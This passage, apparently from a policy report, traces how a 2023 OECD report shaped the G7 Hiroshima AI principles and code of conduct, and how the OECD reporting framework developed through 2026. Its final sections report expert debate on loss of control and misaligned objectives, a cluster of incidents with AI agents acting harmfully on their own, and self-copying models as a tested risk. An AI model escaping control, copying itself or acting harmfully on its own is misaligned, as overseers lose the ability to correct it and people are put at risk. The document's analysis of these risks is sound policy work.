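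The framework applied the eleven principles to everyone who develops, provides or uses advanced AI systems, including users of open-source models, as far as each principle is relevant to their role. The ministers added a twelfth principle, on trustworthy and responsible use, in which they asked people and organisations to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's. They gave disinformation as an example of a risk that advanced AI can make worse. The word does not appear in the October principles, although disinformation was the risk that every government had named in the questionnaire.

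### Joint projects against disinformation

In their 7 September statement, the ministers tied a specific proposal to the report only in their plans for joint projects. They wrote that these could include projects "identified by G7 members" in the report, and gave the example of research into technology for detecting AI-enabled disinformation.

In the next paragraph they welcomed the Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI, an international competition for ways to counter disinformation. The OECD designed it with AI Commons and the German engineering association VDE. Their partners included GPAI, UNESCO, the Inter-American Development Bank and the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE. Teams would submit ideas and prototypes, and a jury would judge whether the entries were innovative and feasible. According to the OECD's *Call for Partners*, the organisers hoped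 to produce "tangible evidence about what works and what doesn't", which other countries could use.

Such evidence would have been useful, because the report tested no remedies for disinformation. But the competition did not come from the report. The OECD was already looking for partners in July, and The Innovator's *News In Context* quotes an OECD statement about the competition from 19 July, seven weeks before the report came out. In September the ministers expected the competition to start later that year, but in December they were still describing its aims and had no results to announce.

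### How much came from the report

The report's main concerns fared very differently in the final texts.

Security and safety received the most coverage, with principles on testing, problems after release, security controls and research. Principle 3 covers transparency. All of these principles were on the September list, mostly in language close to the White House commitments, so they would probably have been included without the OECD report.

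Principle 7 only partly addresses disinformation. A watermark can show that a model made a picture but not whether the picture is misleading, and someone spreading falsehoods can use a model that adds no watermark. The code goes further by listing disinformation among the risks to test for and the subjects to research.

Fairness has no principle of its own. It appears in the introduction as a value to respect, and the explanation of principle 11 mentions harmful biases in training data. Under the code, companies should test for bias and report on it. The report's influence was weakest on fairness, since the ministers named it as a key concern on the same day they published ten principles that did not include it.

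Intellectual property and privacy provide the best evidence that the report influenced the guiding principles. The September list mentioned privacy only as a type of policy for companies to disclose and did not mention intellectual property. The ministers promised to "continue to consider" both, and by mid-October both were in principle 11. The White House commitments cannot explain this, because none of them protects the copyright of artists and writers whose work companies use for training.

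Even so, other explanations are at least as good. The ministers had put copyright on the agenda at Takasaki in April, before the questionnaire existed. The G7's privacy authorities had made detailed demands about personal data in a June statement, which the ministers welcomed in December. The report may have helped by showing officials that most G7 governments shared these two concerns, which would make it harder for any one government to keep copyright and personal data out.

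The official claims for the report are modest. The ministers acknowledged its "important role as input to discussions" on the principles and code, and the OECD said it "helped inform and structure" the talks. Neither identified a sentence that the report had changed. The report probably helped governments agree on which subjects to cover, while the American commitments supplied much of the wording.

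## Company reporting and the changing list of risks, 2024 to 2026

When G7 leaders welcomed the code of conduct in October 2023, there was no way to tell whether a company was following it. Italy took up the problem during its G7 presidency in 2024. After a ministerial declaration in Trento that March, the G7's working group of digital officials asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. This led to the reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe their own practices.

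From 9 July to 6 September 2024, 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included developers of advanced AI systems, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. Half of the countries were outside the G7, and no organisation from Italy or France took part.

A task force of 17 organisations also advised on the design. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 14 companies among them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers helped shape the questions they would later answer.

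### How the reporting framework works

The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and information security
3. transparency reports on advanced AI systems
4. governance and the handling of incidents
5. ways to authenticate content and trace its origin
6. research and investment in safety
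7. benefits for people and the world

Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI systems can take part if they come from an OECD or GPAI member country, or from one that has adopted the OECD AI Principles. They must answer every question and attest that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the report in full. It may delist an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting or acts contrary to its report.

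In the first version, organisations wrote answers of any length in their own words, which was hard for small companies with no policy staff. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 at an industry event alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. It keeps the same seven sections but combines multiple-choice and written answers. It also separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role, and it takes account of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Multiple-choice answers should be easier to compare, but they give readers less detail to examine than written ones.

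### Who has reported

Sources disagree about the number of reports from 2025 mainly because they counted at different times.

| Date | Total reports | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| End of April 2025 | 19 | First round |
| September 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital reported in May |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA reported |
| End of December 2025 | 25 | Infosys reported |

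*Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD's current web page on the scheme, wrongly lists 25 reports in the OECD's 2025 analysis. The analysis covered 20, and the OECD published it in September, before the last five reports existed.

By 30 November 2026, the OECD's list had 35 more reports, 31 of them dated 2 October. Sixteen came from organisations that had reported in 2025, counting an unnamed American entry that is almost certainly Google. The other 19 came from newcomers, bringing the total since the launch to 44 organisations. Ten of the newcomers were French, including the Paris transport operator RATP. No French organisation had reported in 2025, and France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so encouragement from the French government probably helped. Nine of the first 25 organisations were from Japan, which started the process.

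When version 2.0 came out, 57 organisations had pledged to use it, but fewer than half of them had a new report online by late November. Mistral AI and Amazon were among those without one. Nine organisations that reported in 2025 had not renewed their reports, which were still listed although all were more than a year old. Meta has never reported, despite its place on the task force, and the list includes no Chinese developer.

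Governments have been easier to sign up because they don't have to fill in the questionnaire. A "Friends Group" of 57 countries and one region supports the Hiroshima process and adopted an action plan in Tokyo on 16 March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The launch of version 2.0 two months later is the most recent step directly linked to the G7.

### The 2023 concerns in company reports

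In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. The reporting organisations ranged from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to a preparatory school in South Korea. Larger technology companies generally had more advanced methods, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. It is based on 24 reports, 110 responses to a survey of people working on AI, and interviews with some of those involved. A June 2026 guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives the wording of the questions and the usual answers. Together, these sources show how companies responded to the concerns that governments named in 2023.

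To address disinformation, the OECD asks how users can know they are dealing with an AI system, and whether the organisation labels or watermarks what its systems produce. It also asks about research on disinformation. Most organisations reported telling users about AI through notices in their products or terms of use. Far fewer had technical tools for tracing content, which the OECD (2025) described as "limited beyond some large firms".

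Text is especially hard to watermark. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared eight leading models and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro watermarked its text by choosing words in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Only approved journalists, media professionals and researchers could use the detector, after joining a waiting list. OpenAI had developed a text watermark but not deployed it. The company worried that people could defeat the watermark by altering the whole text, and that it would stigmatise people who write in English as a second language. The institute found no text watermark for Anthropic's, Meta's or xAI's models. For three Chinese models, it cited a 2025 national standard that makes marking compulsory.

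The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise described the use of marking and tracing tools as inconsistent. Two years after the G7 included watermarking in its principles, readers still could not assume that unmarked text came from a person.

Many organisations reported taking precautions at three stages to protect intellectual property. When collecting data, they might filter out illegal sources and respect robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website its owner doesn't want automated tools to visit. During training, they might remove duplicates, because a model is more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in its training data. After training, they might stop the model from reproducing song lyrics or extracts from books.

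These precautions reduce copying but do not settle the 2023 dispute over whether developers may train on protected work without permission. The first version of the questionnaire did not ask about permission or payment. An opt-out also puts the burden on authors, who have to know about it and use it before the data is collected. A separate question on intellectual property concerned the companies' own secrets, including how they guard unreleased models against theft.

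On privacy, organisations said they gave users control over personal data, encrypted or anonymised it, and promised in contracts not to train models on it. Some keep no record of what business customers type or receive. But Bogen and colleagues found that companies tended to confirm they had privacy policies without explaining them. The companies gave little detail on how they disguised personal information in training data, or stopped a model from revealing what it had learned from users' prompts. The G7's privacy authorities had asked about the same problems in June 2023.

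**Transparency.** Companies that sell to the public usually publish "system cards", documents that describe what a model can do, how its developer tested it and where it fails. Suppliers to other businesses often put this information in contracts, which outsiders cannot read. Answers to the OECD's question about the sources of training data varied in detail, and some organisations gave the full account only to customers. BABL AI's *OECD Maps Data Collection Mechanisms Driving AI Training* describes a separate OECD paper, which found that most developers of foundation models were reluctant to disclose their training data because of legal risk and competition. Many organisations shared the results of risk evaluations with governments and academics, but few reported sharing them with campaign groups and other civil society organisations.

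The reports describe more activity in safety and security than in any other area. Many organisations described red-teaming, and developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which a new ability triggers extra safeguards. A few organisations were looking at security problems that AI as capable as people might create. The number of companies with a published plan for testing and limiting dangerous abilities more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. However, companies rarely gave error rates or test scores in their reports to the OECD, so readers could learn that a company had tested a model but not how the model performed.

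### What unverified reports are worth

The reports range from 9 to 60 pages. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues read, thirteen described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on models. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out. A customer comparing two suppliers would often be unable to tell whose safeguards were better.

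Companies with more resources did not always report in more detail. Some developers of foundation models had the staff to answer fully and faced the most public scrutiny, but they relied on links to their own documents and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. A company can also change or delete a linked page after filing its report, which makes its practices harder to track from year to year.

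*Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes how the Japanese telecoms company KDDI prepared its report. KDDI gave the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. Staff then checked the drafts, and executives approved the submission. The method is sensible for a company that wants to avoid leaking secrets, but it mostly collects what the company had already published, which shows that a report may require little new information.

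The OECD argues that voluntary reporting spreads good practice and gives companies in different countries a common format, which could reduce the number of separate forms that regulators demand. Participants also said that reporting had improved coordination among their technical, legal and executive teams, which is plausible even if no outsider reads the reports. They strongly opposed ranking the reports, saying that this would punish companies for being honest about their weaknesses. Their objection has some force while nobody verifies the answers, because a company could get the highest score by writing well.

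The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a blog post about the first round, calls transparency "a norm, not an exception". Twenty volunteers are too few to support that claim, and they were probably more open than the companies that did not take part. Bogen and colleagues recommended that organisations say which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did the audit and what they found. Disclosing this would improve the framework's credibility more than adding participants would.

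### Later lists of risks

The OECD was already studying a longer list of dangers when it published the 2023 report. Less than two weeks later, on 18 and 20 September, its Expert Group on AI Futures discussed early results from a survey on future risks, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). The surveyed experts disagreed sharply about loss of control, and the OECD later described the disagreement. Some argued that people could lose control of a system with human-level or greater abilities because developers cannot reliably make such a system do what people want. Others doubted that such systems were plausible, or thought that the debate distracted from nearer risks.

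The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published on 14 November 2024, draws on the group's work and names ten priority risks. The table compares them with the concerns from 2023.

| 2023 concern | Place among the ten risks of November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Disinformation | Listed, together with manipulation and fraud |
| Intellectual property | No heading of its own |
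| Privacy | Listed, together with surveillance |
| Bias and discrimination | An example of misaligned objectives |
| Transparency | Listed as opacity and weak accountability |
| Security and safety | Listed as cyberattacks and as failures in critical systems |

The other risks in the 2024 list are races between developers, misaligned objectives, concentration of power, governments that cannot keep up with the technology, and greater inequality. A misaligned system pursues something other than what people intended. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* gives the example of a recruitment system that learns to repeat old discrimination from past decisions, and adds that misalignment could have catastrophic consequences as systems become more autonomous. The OECD did not list loss of control separately, but it included misalignment, the technical problem behind it. The experts had agreed more about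 misalignment than about loss of control.

Governments in 2023 named near-term concerns, while the experts were thinking about the future, which may explain why copyright dropped off the list. Its absence doesn't mean the dispute was over, since the OECD was asking companies about copyright three months later. Races and the concentration of power come from the behaviour of companies and states, so they are easy to leave out of a questionnaire about the risks and benefits of a technology.

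### Incidents since 2023

News reports give a rough check on both lists. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* shows that media coverage of AI incidents has grown, but more slowly than coverage of AI in general. The steep rise in the 2023 report therefore calls for even more caution now than it did at the time. Incidents' falling share of AI news does not mean that harm is falling, because newspapers could simply be printing more about other topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

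The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes gained a larger share of coverage, while others came and went or declined. In 2025 the OECD also proposed 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries could report incidents in the same way.

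The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, added 148 entries from May to July 2026, but Atherton (2026) warns that some concern older events, so the number is not a rate of new harm. Scams using deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's face or voice, remained prominent in the database's previous roundup, and often imitated someone the victim knew or trusted (AI Incident Database, 2026). The G7 governments correctly expected convincing fakes, but they mainly discussed them as a threat to public debate, while much of the recorded harm has been fraud against individuals.

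The same roundup found a "pronounced cluster" of incidents involving AI agents. The leading concerns of 2023 were mostly about what a person might do with a model's output, or what a developer had put into its training data. The clearest gap in that list is a system that takes harmful actions by itself. The broad heading "security and safety" gave governments no reason to prepare for it in particular. The code of conduct came closer, since the risks it lists for testing include offensive hacking and self-copying models.
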